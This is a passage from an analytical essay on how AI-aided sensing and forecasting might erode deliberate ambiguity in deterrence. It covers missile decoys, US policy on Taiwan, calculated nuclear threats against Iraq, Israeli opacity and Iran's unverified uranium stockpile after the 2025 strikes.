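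These cases are only a rough guide to a nuclear strike. A Russian crew that fires at a wooden launcher wastes one missile and can do better next time, whereas an attacker attempting a disarming strike gets no second try, which favours the defender. But Ukrainian crews also learn which decoys work by watching what the enemy hits, and no nuclear state has tested its decoys that way.

### RAND on hiding and finding

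In a January 2026 RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues examined hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions. They concluded that the US military should look for ways to use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they think the fog of war will persist and might even thicken.

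They imagine software that would manage deception across a whole battlefield. It could direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, move troops when satellites were out of view, generate fake radio traffic and sometimes reveal real units to add to the confusion. Past deceptions often depended on gifted amateurs, like the British planners who led Germany to expect the 1944 landings at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. AI could make the work systematic. The searcher's AI would face the NP-hard problem of combining data from its sensors, and even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have.

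Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so it isn't independent support for his argument. Its appeal to NP-hardness needs the same qualifications as his. It also covers warfare in general, and hiding a tank brigade until it attacks tomorrow is a different task from hiding a nuclear force for decades. The report also finds that AI lets militaries field large numbers of cheap robots. These would make good decoys, but a searcher could also send cheap drones to inspect every decoy up close.

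### Hiding weapons and hiding an attack

If Geist is right, nuclear deterrence may survive better sensors. But Perry World House's essay on military AI warns that deception also makes it harder to judge a rival's capabilities, intentions and credibility. Whether it is safe to restore ambiguity through deception depends largely on what is hidden.

When weapons are hidden, an attacker can't be sure a first strike would work, which is a reason to wait. But a government that can't tell whether it is under attack may have a reason to fire before it loses its forces. False tracks on a warning radar, a forged military order, or a synthetic video of a president announcing war could create this second kind of uncertainty.

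Suppose that at a tense moment there is a 1 percent chance that an attack is under way. The warning system catches 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time when there is none. An alarm then has about a 91 percent chance of being real. If someone learns to feed the system false tracks and raises the false-alarm rate to 5 percent, an alarm has only about a 17 percent chance of being real. Officers should then trust each alarm much less, but they will face 50 times as many false ones.

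A state with a quiet submarine at sea can wait for proof before acting on a doubtful alarm, but a state that depends on launch on warning may lose its silos before the proof arrives. It has to choose between launching on what is probably a false alarm and giving up the protection it built its warning system to provide.

A government with no plans to attack normally wants its rival to know that. Governments preparing an attack gain most from uncertainty about it, although a third party that wanted two enemies to fight might also create that uncertainty.

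It may be hard to produce the safer fog without the dangerous kind. If 450 decoys drive out of their garrisons with 50 launchers during a crisis, the rival sees what looks like 500 launchers preparing for war. Jamming a radar satellite hides the trucks below it, but could also look like the start of an attack. Geist's book describes what he calls engineered multistability, arranging the evidence so that it supports several reasonable interpretations and the rival can't confirm any of them. This is useful for hiding which valley holds a launcher, but much less safe when one of the interpretations is that the launcher is about to fire.

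Decoys can also make a rival too confident. If it can't tell how many of the 500 vehicles are real, it may guess five when there are 50, and a state that has spent years faking launchers will struggle to prove that it has more. Decoys would also undermine arms control, since agreements like the 1972 one depend on accurate satellite counts. Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world", in which even sincere attempts to be open would fail to reassure because each side would suspect the other of faking.

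Deception may not reassure the government that uses it, either, so it may do little to reduce the temptation to automate nuclear systems. A government can count its silos and estimate how many warheads it would take to destroy them, but it can't easily find out whether its decoys still work, because a rival that has learned to see through them has good reason to keep that secret.

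## Can an ambiguous alliance promise survive if rivals can predict the decision?

The decoys that hide missile launchers can't hide whether one country would go to war for another. The most important current case is US policy on Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that China claims as its own territory. For decades Washington has declined to say whether it would fight for the island. From a reliable forecast of that decision, China could conclude that it was safe to attack, or Taiwan could conclude that it was safe to provoke China. Whether such a forecast is possible depends partly on whether Washington has already decided.

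### What Washington has promised

Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, when the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing. As Small Wars Journal explains, the act requires the United States to supply Taiwan with arms for self-defence and to maintain the capacity to resist Chinese coercion or aggression. It describes any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force as "of grave concern". If that danger arises, the president and Congress must decide on "appropriate action", which might or might not be military.

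Congress left the gap in the Taiwan Relations Act because, after the Vietnam War, its members did not want to give a president open-ended authority to send troops to Asia again, according to James Lee (2023) in *Dispatch from Taiwan*. The gap was not originally meant to deter anyone, but officials later made it a strategy. *The U.S. posture of “strategic ambiguity” has helped keep the peace*, by Steven Goldstein (2020), recounts that when Chinese officials asked in 1995 what the United States would do in a Taiwan crisis, the assistant defense secretary Joseph Nye answered, "We don't know and you don't know", and said that it would depend on the circumstances.

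Two other commitments limit what Washington can offer Beijing. Under the Six Assurances, which date from the Reagan administration, the United States has not agreed to consult China about arms sales to Taiwan. American officials also usually say that they "do not support" independence for Taiwan, rather than that they oppose it.

### The policy in late 2026

President Biden said several times that he would defend Taiwan, though official policy stayed the same. President Trump has moved in the other direction. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) describes his remarks around his May summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing. Asked whether the United States would defend Taiwan, he replied that "there's only one person that knows that", meaning himself. He complained that Taiwan's leaders were counting on American support, and said he was not looking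 to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war. He also called a delayed $14 billion arms package a "good negotiating chip" and discussed arms sales with Xi, which may have breached the Six Assurances. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that anything had changed.

At the White House on September 24, Xi publicly urged Trump for the first time to change the American wording and "oppose" Taiwan's independence (Gan and Jiang, *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*, 2026). The American ambassador in Beijing said afterwards that policy had not changed (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and China's state news agency reported that Trump had used the old wording, that the United States "does not support" independence (Outlook India, *Trump Xi Taiwan*, 2026). The arms package was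 still waiting for his approval (ABC News, *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan*, 2026).

The official formula survived the year, but a forecaster in Beijing has much more evidence to use than a year ago because Trump has talked so freely about what Taiwan is worth to him.

### A promise with two audiences

The policy is meant to restrain both Beijing and Taipei. China hesitates to attack because the United States might defend Taiwan, and Taiwan hesitates to risk an attack by declaring independence because that defense isn't assured.

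The second purpose is to counter what economists call moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Brett Benson's *Constructing International Security* traces the American version to 1954, when Chinese forces were shelling Quemoy, a small island that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held just off the mainland coast. The United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan but left open whether it would defend Quemoy. President Eisenhower's officials feared that a firm promise would let the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, drag the United States into a war with China. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called this approach "deterrence by uncertainty".

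Benson found that ambiguous alliance promises are fairly common. Of 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to a member, 46 left the allies free to decide whether to defend it. Another 74 promised to defend the member whatever happened, and 139 applied only if an outsider started the war.

Schelling thought a visible loophole only weakened a threat, and gave the treatment of Quemoy as an example. Benson replies that Schelling left out the ally's behaviour. If a firm promise would lead the ally to start a conflict, a weaker one can be better for peace. Benson models an ambiguous promise as a believable commitment to intervene with some real probability, such as 25 percent, rather than as a bluff.

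Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations reopened the debate in *American Support for Taiwan Must Be Unambiguous* (Foreign Affairs, 2020). They accepted that ambiguity had served both purposes but argued that it was unlikely to deter a stronger and more assertive China. They wanted the United States to say that it would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan.

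*‘Strategic Clarity’ Won’t Solve the United States’ Taiwan Dilemma* (The Diplomat, 2020) argued that a pledge means little unless the United States is certain to have the capacity to carry it out. Benson (2022), in *Why it makes sense for the U.S. to not commit*, added that a new commitment would take time to become a credible defence, and China would have a reason to strike before then. He thinks China attacked islands in the Taiwan Strait in 1954 partly to block the treaty then under negotiation. A model that predicted Washington was moving toward a firm commitment could also prompt an early attack.

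Opinions still vary widely. A Brookings series with RAND in March 2026 included both *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* and *A strategy for staying out*, which argues that the commitment was a small burden in 1979 because American military dominance in the strait was largely assured, but that this is no longer the case.

### The range in which ambiguity works

Let p be the chance that the United States would intervene. Suppose China gains 40 if it attacks and the United States stays out, and loses 60 if the United States fights. An attack is then worth 40(1 − p) − 60p, or 40 − 100p, so China attacks only if p is below 40 percent.

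Suppose also that China would certainly attack if Taiwan declared independence. Taiwan gains 30 if the United States then defends it and loses 70 if not. Declaring independence is therefore worth 30p − 70(1 − p), or 100p − 70, to Taiwan, so it does so only if p is above 70 percent. If neither side acts, both get zero.

| Chance of US intervention | Value to China of attacking | Value to Taiwan of declaring independence | Result |
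|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | −60 | China attacks |
| 35% | 5 | −35 | China attacks |
| 50% | −10 | −20 | Both hold back |
| 65% | −25 | −5 | Both hold back |
| 90% | −50 | 20 | Taiwan declares independence |

Ambiguity keeps the peace only while China and Taiwan both put the chance that the United States would fight between 40 and 70 percent. A perfect forecast would move that estimate to 0 or 100 percent, so it would always remove the restraint on one of them. A mediocre forecast could be enough. If both sides start at 50 percent, and a tool is right 60 percent of the time whichever way the decision would go, a report that the United States would stay out lowers China's estimate to 40 percent, the edge of attacking. Taiwan would act on a report that the United States would fight only if the tool were right at least 70 percent of the time.

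The effect of a forecast depends on who sees it. If China alone learns that intervention is 90 percent likely, it is deterred more firmly, and Taiwan is no bolder. If Taiwan alone learns that the chance is 10 percent, it becomes more careful and may spend more on its own defence. The danger arises when China sees a low forecast or Taiwan sees a high one.

The range of p that restrains both sides can also close without any forecast, because China loses less by fighting the United States as its forces improve. If its loss falls from 60 to 10, China attacks whenever p is below 80 percent, while Taiwan still declares independence above 70 percent. No value of p then restrains both, which is the model's version of the situation Haass and Sacks feared.

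### What is there to predict?

A forecasting model might be trying to predict any of three different things.

- **A decision already made and hidden.** If Trump meant literally that he knows what he would do, there is a fact to find. A spy could steal it, or software might piece it together from intercepted conversations and orders to commanders.
- **A disposition that leaders haven't examined.** A president may never have thought seriously about losing two aircraft carriers for Taiwan. Nobody has a record of the answer, but his past conduct might show which way he leans.
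- **A choice that will depend on events.** The president might fight if Chinese missiles killed Americans in Japan and stay out if China only stopped ships. Nye's answer in 1995 described this kind of uncertainty.

Only the hidden decision is a secret in the ordinary sense. Even learning it would help China less than it seems, because a decision made before a war doesn't bind the president, who can change his mind if one starts.

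Governments are already trying to model leaders' dispositions. The CIA has built a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). But leaders rarely decide alone. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) notes that a simulation of foreign-policy advisers has to specify whose views the leader hears and who makes the final decision. It cites an experiment in which groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and changed their minds less when new information arrived. A good model of Trump could therefore still mispredict what he would do after arguing with his generals.

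Choices that depend on events are the hardest to forecast, because an attack can change how much the defender values the ally. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson left South Korea outside the line he said American forces would defend. North Korea invaded in June, and President Truman sent troops within days. A forecaster who had read every American document in May would probably have predicted that the United States would stay out. Modern War Institute's *The Corcyra Dilemma* argues similarly that a challenge over Taiwan could leave Washington less free to stay out than it thought it would be.

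If most of the uncertainty is of this kind, the best possible forecast might be a 50 percent chance that the United States would fight. China would still be unsure despite knowing everything there was to know, so both sides in the example above would continue to hold back.

### When an honest 50 percent could still do harm

A forecast of 50 percent might be an average of very different chances for different kinds of attack, such as 90 percent for an invasion that begins with strikes on American bases and 10 percent for a blockade. If a successful blockade gained China only 20 instead of 40, and China still lost 60 if the United States fought, a blockade would have a positive expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 60, or 12. A tool that broke the forecast down by scenario would show China which kind of attack carried the least risk, even if it couldn't predict the president's decision with certainty.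 This seems the most realistic way for forecasting to weaken the promise, although China's planners can already make rougher guesses about each scenario.

People often treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Many would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn they know is half red than from one whose mixture they don't know, a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg made famous. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* applies this to Taiwan in a formal model. In the model, deterrence is strongest when the odds of US intervention are left unknown, because China then behaves as if the United States would intervene and Taiwan behaves as if it would not.

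Ellsberg's kind of ambiguity could deter both sides even where no single probability would. Suppose China attacks if it thinks the chance that the United States would defend Taiwan is below 80 percent, and Taiwan declares independence if it thinks the chance is above 70 percent. If China fears that the chance is 90 percent and Taiwan fears that it is 30 percent, both hold back. If a forecast then persuades both that it is 75 percent, both have reason to act. A trusted forecast would therefore leave Benson's kind of ambiguity intact, because his consists of a probability, but could ruin Ellsberg's. It is unclear which kind describes the real governments better. Ellsberg's requires both governments to assume the worst, and leaders planning wars have often assumed the best.

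A wrong forecast can also do harm. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) warns that Chinese military AI trained on politically filtered intelligence could make Beijing overconfident. If China believes that p is 10 percent when it is 70 percent, it expects an average gain of 30 from an attack that will bring an average loss of 30. As with the forecasting scores discussed earlier, good results on ordinary questions do not guarantee accuracy here. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* adds that language models in simulated crises can sound confident while showing strong biases, with one Chinese model choosing the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time.

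### What stockpiles and deployments already show

China can tell without AI that the United States is short of missiles. The Center for a New American Security argued in *Beijing Sees One Theater. Washington Should, Too* (2026) that the Iran war was draining critical American munitions while Trump sent mixed signals. Benson noted in 2022 that Taiwan's position differs from Japan's and South Korea's. The United States has a formal structure for military cooperation with both Japan and South Korea, but it shares no bases with Taiwan and holds no large joint exercises there.

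These facts probably give Beijing better evidence than any speech of what the United States could do, but weaker evidence of what it would choose to do. An empty magazine makes intervention less likely and also less damaging to China if it happens. In the example, a fall in China's loss from 60 to 40 raises its threshold from 40 to 50 percent, so an ambiguous promise that had comfortably deterred China is now close to failing, although nobody has learned anything about the president.

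Military movements in a crisis would reveal more about the president's choice, though how much more depends on how easily a bluffing president could imitate them. Suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that the United States would fight, and then an aircraft carrier heads for Taiwan. If a president who meant to fight would send one 90 percent of the time and a bluffing president would send one 60 percent of the time, China's estimate rises only to 60 percent. Suppose instead that software detects ammunition and blood supplies moving to bases in Japan, which a president who meant to fight would order 80 percent of the time and a bluffing president 20 percent. That would raise the estimate from 50 percent to 80 percent. AI's advantage is finding these logistical signs early. Signs that the United States is preparing to fight strengthen deterrence, but their absence could weaken it.

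Deployments might also affect opinion in Taiwan. *Taiwanese Public Opinion on the Chinese and US Military Presence* uses an October 2020 online survey experiment to test whether Chinese aggression or the prospect of American military help changes support there for formal independence. If American deployments raise that support, they could encourage Taiwan as a firm promise might, even while American statements stay vague.

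### What surveys in Taiwan have found

Researchers can't run experiments on Xi Jinping, so almost all the direct evidence concerns Taiwan's side of the arrangement. *The Ambiguity of Strategic Clarity* (Iain Johnston, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) reports two survey experiments on random samples of Taiwan's population.

In a November 2019 survey, each respondent read one of six versions of a scenario in which China attacked Taiwan. Taiwan either had or had not declared independence, and the United States stayed neutral, hesitated or came to its defence. Respondents then rated their willingness to fight on a ten-point scale. Their willingness rose as American support became firmer and was lower if Taiwan had declared independence first.

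In November 2020 the researchers varied how certain American help was and asked people how likely they were to support independence. When help went from uncertain to certain, overall support rose from about 39 to about 47 percent. The share very likely to support independence rose from 15 to 20 percent, and the share somewhat likely rose from 24 to 27 percent.

Both camps can use these results. Firm support makes people more willing to resist, which should deter China, but also more supportive of independence, which should alarm it. However, the independence question was about what people would support if China used force, so the results don't show that voters would provoke an attack in peacetime because they trusted the United States.

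Other surveys give reasons to doubt that ambiguity restrains Taiwan. Benson reports that 60 to 75 percent of respondents in one survey series from 2002 to 2020 expected the United States to send troops if China attacked, and regards this as overconfidence. In a survey that Lee helped to run, 43 percent thought the United States would intervene even if Taiwan changed the status quo first, yet the vast majority preferred the status quo. Lee concludes that Taiwan's caution comes from its own preferences. This is plausible because a war on the island would be terrible even with American help.

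If Lee is right, the upper threshold hardly matters. A forecast that the United States would certainly fight would do little harm, and a firm promise would do less harm than Benson fears. A forecast that it would stay out would still be dangerous, and the 2019 experiment suggests that people in Taiwan would become less willing to fight if China published it. Taiwanese confidence in the United States has already slipped. In a March 2025 survey of 1,249 adults, 44 percent expected Trump to be less committed to Taiwan's security than Biden had been, and about 10 percent expected him to be more committed (Taipei Times, 2025).

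However, presidents and legislatures would decide whether to declare independence, and a small determined group might react to American support differently from the average survey respondent. T. Y. Wang (2025), in *Strategic Ambiguity or Strategic Clarity*, examined twenty years of survey data and still found ambiguity crucial to peace, though he thinks the policy needs adjusting and that ambiguity and clarity aren't the only options. Johnston and his co-authors similarly suggest that deterrence would be strongest if Washington were committed both to defending Taiwan and to preventing its formal independence.

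Better sensors might make such a conditional promise easier to keep. In Benson's account, the United States chose ambiguity in 1954 partly because outsiders could not easily tell who had started a skirmish around the offshore islands. If satellites and software could now identify the attacker quickly, the United States could promise to fight only when China attacked first, and would rely less on doubt to restrain Taiwan. But who attacked first would still be open to dispute in a blockade or a cyberattack.

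### NATO's promise

Advocates of a firm commitment often point to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, as Just Security's *Strategic Ambiguity Isn’t Working to Deter China on Taiwan* does. Article 5 is less binding than its reputation suggests. Each member must help an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary", and Lee notes that the treaty doesn't guarantee an American military response. The NATO promise is more believable than the one to Taiwan largely because American troops live in Europe and train with the armies they would fight beside.

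NATO also needs ambiguity less, since its members mostly don't need to be restrained from starting wars with Russia. An accurate forecast that the allies would fight would therefore strengthen deterrence without doing harm, but a forecast that some of them wouldn't fight could weaken it. Because each government decides separately what action is necessary, Russia could use a good model of all 32 to look for the ally that the others were least willing to defend.

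## What happens to unstated nuclear thresholds and undeclared arsenals?

A government that goes to war for an ally may later have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Most nuclear states keep the conditions for that decision vague, some don't publish how many weapons they have, and Israel won't confirm that it has any. AI seems to threaten this ambiguity less than it threatens hidden missile launchers, because a threshold may not exist until a leader faces the choice, and a widely known arsenal can go officially unacknowledged for decades. The danger is greater when rivals suspect a state of secretly building weapons, as Iraq and Iran show.

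### The warning to Iraq in 1991

In January 1991, as an American-led coalition prepared to attack the Iraqi army in Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush wanted to deter Saddam Hussein from using chemical or biological weapons. In a letter dated January 9, Bush warned that the American people would "demand the strongest possible response". Secretary of State James Baker gave a similar warning to the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might retaliate with tactical nuclear weapons. He called this policy of leaving open whether the response would be nuclear calculated ambiguity.

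*Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) quotes the memoirs of Bush and Baker, which show that Bush had already ruled out nuclear retaliation at Camp David in December. A perfect spy in the White House would therefore have told Saddam that the nuclear threat was empty. The spy would also have told him that Baker was serious when he promised Aziz that the United States would remove the regime if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons.

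Iraq did not use them. Wafic al-Samarrai, the head of Iraqi military intelligence, later said he had told Saddam that the Americans would certainly answer with nuclear weapons. Sagan gives several reasons for caution. Saddam gained sympathy by posing as the victim of nuclear threats, and it was easier to tell his commanders that he had saved Iraqis from a holocaust than that he had feared for himself. Bush's letter had also forbidden terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, but Iraq did both. Sagan rightly concludes that nobody knows what effect the nuclear threat had.

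The memoirs made American policy more transparent, but only after the war. Sagan expected them to push later presidents toward more explicit threats, because rivals who knew that Bush had been bluffing might dismiss another vague threat. A president could face the same pressure during a crisis if a forecasting model led rivals to believe that a threat was probably a bluff.

### The commitment trap

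Sagan's main objection to calculated ambiguity is that if it deters a rival, it does so by making the president more likely to carry out the threat. He calls this the commitment trap. A rival can judge for itself what interests are at stake and how destructive a war would be, so a president's threat shouldn't change its view of either. The threat changes only how much reputation the president would lose by doing nothing.

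Suppose that without a threat of nuclear retaliation, the chance of a chemical attack is 20 percent, and the chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons is 5 percent. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 1 percent. Suppose also that a threat would cut the chance of an attack to 8 percent but raise the chance of a nuclear answer to 25 percent. The overall chance of nuclear use would double to 2 percent, even though a chemical attack would be less likely. With a 25 percent chance of a nuclear answer, the threat would reduce the chance of nuclear use only if it cut the chance of an attack below 4 percent.

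Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, asked how there could be a trap when the United States had never promised a nuclear response. Sagan's best evidence is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, President Kennedy said only that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, and that the United States would act. In October, he told his advisers that doing nothing after saying this would increase the risks.

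A vague warning did bind Kennedy, but to a blockade, not a nuclear strike. President Obama was less bound by his. In 2012 he called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line, but in 2013 he held back from a strike after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Vague threats seem to put pressure on leaders, who sometimes resist it, and this makes their response harder for both them and their rivals to predict.

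### How three governments word their conditions

Every American nuclear posture review has kept calculated ambiguity, according to the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a foreign-policy group. In the 2022 review, the Biden administration said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners.

Britain said in its Integrated Review of March 2021 that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies. The government said it would stay deliberately ambiguous about when, how and at what scale it would use them. France reserves nuclear weapons for defending its vital interests, which its presidents decline to define. It also keeps the option of a single nuclear strike as a final warning before a larger one.

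Britain and France now disclose less about the size of their nuclear arsenals. In its 2021 review, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads and stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile, deployed warheads and deployed missiles. It argued that withholding them would complicate an attacker's calculations.

On March 2, 2026, President Macron made a similar change in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base. He ordered an increase in French warheads, the first since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. He added that "we will no longer communicate figures regarding our nuclear arsenal", as translated in European Pravda's *Macron* (2026). Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) puts the current arsenal at around 290 warheads and notes that France had long been open about the arsenal's size.

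Macron also announced what he called forward deterrence, under which allies would take part in French nuclear exercises and French nuclear-capable aircraft would fly over and temporarily deploy to some of their countries. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) lists Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden as participating allies. The Egmont Institute's *Dissuasion avancée* stresses that Macron presented the plan as a complement to NATO's deterrent.

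France is hiding the number of its warheads while making its forces more visible. Satellites will easily spot French bombers at a Polish airfield, and Macron presumably wants Moscow to see them. Their presence suggests that France cares about Poland, but doesn't show what would make a French president use them. Warheads are harder to count because they sit inside missiles and bunkers. But even an exact count from AI wouldn't make France or Britain much easier to disarm, since both rely mainly on keeping a submarine hidden at sea.

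### Is there a threshold to find?

Some thresholds are written down. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported on leaked Russian military files from 2008 to 2014 that gave criteria for using tactical nuclear weapons, including the loss of 20 percent of Russia's missile submarines. A model that could reconstruct such files would reveal how officers were trained to think, but a president would not be bound to follow them.

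On taking office, each British prime minister records a decision in letters that tell the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters cover only that extreme case. They stay in safes aboard the submarines, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. A spy could in principle read one, but software could only predict its contents from the prime minister's character.

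Exercises can mislead a forecaster. NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983 ended with a simulated nuclear attack because its purpose was to practise the procedure for ordering one. A model trained on such exercises would probably rate leaders as far more willing to use nuclear weapons than they are.

Past conduct is weak evidence of how likely a government is to use nuclear weapons. None has used them since 1945, but, as with the forecasting scores discussed earlier, a long record without nuclear use barely distinguishes a small risk from one several times larger.

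Often there may be no fixed threshold for a rival to discover. A French president can leave "vital interests" undefined in private as well as in public. Even the best possible forecast would then leave the rival unsure, as in the Taiwan case.

If a definite threshold exists, discovering it could help or harm. Suppose an invader gains 1 point for every kilometre it takes, and loses 300 points if it crosses a line beyond which the defender uses nuclear weapons. It thinks the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 km. Advancing 10 km gains 10 points but carries a 10 percent risk of losing 300, for an average net loss of 20 points. The average loss grows with distance, so the invader stays home. If it learned that the line was at 60 km, it could safely take 59 km.

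Now suppose a more reckless invader counts nuclear retaliation as a loss of only 50. Each extra kilometre is then worth the added risk, so it would advance the full 100 km and certainly provoke a nuclear attack, for a net gain of 50. If it knew that the line was at 60 km, it would stop at 59 km and gain 59 instead. Learning where the line is would therefore prevent a nuclear attack in this case, although it causes an invasion in the first.

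### Israel's open secret

Israel hides less than its policy of nuclear opacity suggests. In *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) and *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010), the historian Avner Cohen traces the policy to a private meeting between President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir in September 1969. No official record of their agreement is public. As Cohen reconstructs it, Israel agreed not to test or declare a nuclear weapon, and the United States agreed to stop sending inspectors to the Dimona reactor and stop pressing Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

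The arrangement did not depend on American or public ignorance. US intelligence had already concluded that Israel had the bomb or was very close to it. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs from inside the plant, and experts who studied his evidence thought Israel might have between 100 and 200 weapons. Israel kidnapped and imprisoned him, but still neither confirmed nor denied his account.

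Cohen argues that other governments care about whether Israel acknowledges its nuclear weapons. If it did, Egypt's leaders would face public demands to build their own, and Washington would have to explain why it opposes some countries' arsenals but tolerates Israel's. Cohen still criticizes the policy of silence because he thinks it has kept Israelis from debating their own nuclear weapons.

If he is right about how opacity works, AI that counted Israel's warheads would change little. AI that located Israel's missiles and submarines would endanger the country, but for the same reason that it would endanger any other nuclear state.

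### When private knowledge becomes public

The political scientist Austin Carson studied a similar kind of silence in *Secret Wars* (2018). During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. American officials knew but said nothing because they feared the public would demand a wider war. Moscow had its own reasons for silence, so the two enemies cooperated to keep the secret.

When a rival's nuclear capability becomes common knowledge, a government can lose the option of ignoring it. India and Pakistan each believed long before 1998 that the other could build nuclear weapons. In May 1998, India tested several and announced it. Pakistan's government came under intense pressure at home to respond and tested its own 17 days later. The Indian tests also revealed some technical information, but their publicity probably mattered more.

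Carson and Allison Carnegie applied the idea to nuclear inspections. They argue that publicising violations can backfire, because other states may conclude that cheating is common and the rules are failing. A government that discovers a secret programme may therefore prefer to report it confidentially to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

Cheap satellite images and software that labels them make such discretion harder. A newspaper or company that finds a secret site has no reason to protect a tacit understanding between governments. But Vanunu's photographs didn't force governments to act in 1986, and officials can now dismiss a genuine picture as AI-generated. Exposure seems most likely to force a response when it comes from the state itself, as in India, or when the evidence is too strong for officials to ignore.

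### Iraq and deterrence by doubt

Iraq had the reverse of Israel's problem, because it had no weapons but many governments believed it did. Saddam had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops in the 1980s and thought they had helped save his country. After the 1991 war, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons. It did so without inspectors or good records, so it could not prove the weapons were gone when it later admitted destroying them.

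The Duelfer report, published in 2004 by the American-led Iraq Survey Group after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had no significant stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also found that Saddam never reconciled two conflicting aims. He wanted to satisfy inspectors so that the UN would lift its sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to think that he might still have chemical weapons.

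Other evidence supports part of this account. In 2004 Saddam told his FBI interrogator, George Piro, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. Kevin Woods and his co-authors, who used captured records and interviews with Iraqi officials, describe a meeting where Saddam told colleagues that Iraq had no such weapons. He rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so might encourage Israel to attack. Writers later called this policy "deterrence by doubt".

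Historians accept that Saddam feared Iran, but many doubt that he was deliberately bluffing. In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages denying that it had any banned weapons, which is hard to reconcile with an effort to keep Iran afraid of them. Saddam was also a prisoner when he spoke to Piro, and he had reason to present his failure to convince anyone that Iraq had disarmed as a clever strategy.

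Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's "Cheater's Dilemma" (2020) instead attributes the mixed signals to Iraqi leaders' fear that admitting past lies would bring more punishment and no relief, and to their struggle to make their own officials cooperate. Other scholars emphasise Saddam's fear that inspectors would help his enemies find and kill him. Steve Coll's *The Achilles Trap* (2024) adds that Saddam assumed the CIA already knew he had no weapons, so he took American accusations for a pretext. The most defensible view seems to be that Saddam saw some benefit in leaving others unsure whether he had weapons, but that they would have remained unsure even if he had not planned it.

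The captured records also show how accurate intelligence can mislead. In 2002 the United States intercepted Iraqi officers discussing the removal of the words "nerve agents" from their radio instructions. American analysts took this for concealment, but according to Woods and his co-authors, the officers were trying to comply with the UN. Software that transcribed every call perfectly would not have corrected the mistake, and software trained on Iraq's earlier lies might have repeated it.

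In the example of armed and unarmed states, the attacker strikes states it believes are unarmed. The United States, however, attacked Iraq partly because it believed Iraq was armed and would become more dangerous. Proof that Iraq had no weapons would have removed the main public argument for the invasion, although the war's supporters had others. But if Iran had seen the same proof, Iraq would have lost whatever protection it got from Iran's doubt.

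### Iran before and after the strikes of June 2025

By early June 2025, outsiders knew a lot about Iran's nuclear material but much less about its leaders' intentions. Inspectors had measured its uranium and visited its enrichment plants. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium on June 13. By the agency's standard, that would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

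American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israeli officials argued that it had moved closer to one. Iran appears to be following a strategy that the political scientist Vipin Narang calls hedging, which means developing the ability to build a bomb under cover of a civilian programme while putting off the decision to build one.

Israel began bombing on June 13, and the United States joined. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but also ended most inspections. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters story of November 19, 2026, reports that the IAEA still has no access to the bombed sites and its only inspections in the last quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

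| Question | Early June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the enrichment plants? | Inspectors knew the three operating ones | The three are wrecked or badly damaged; the IAEA can't locate a fourth |
| How much highly enriched uranium is there? | About 440.9 kg | Unverified |
| Where is it? | Mostly under inspection | Much of it probably in tunnels at Isfahan |
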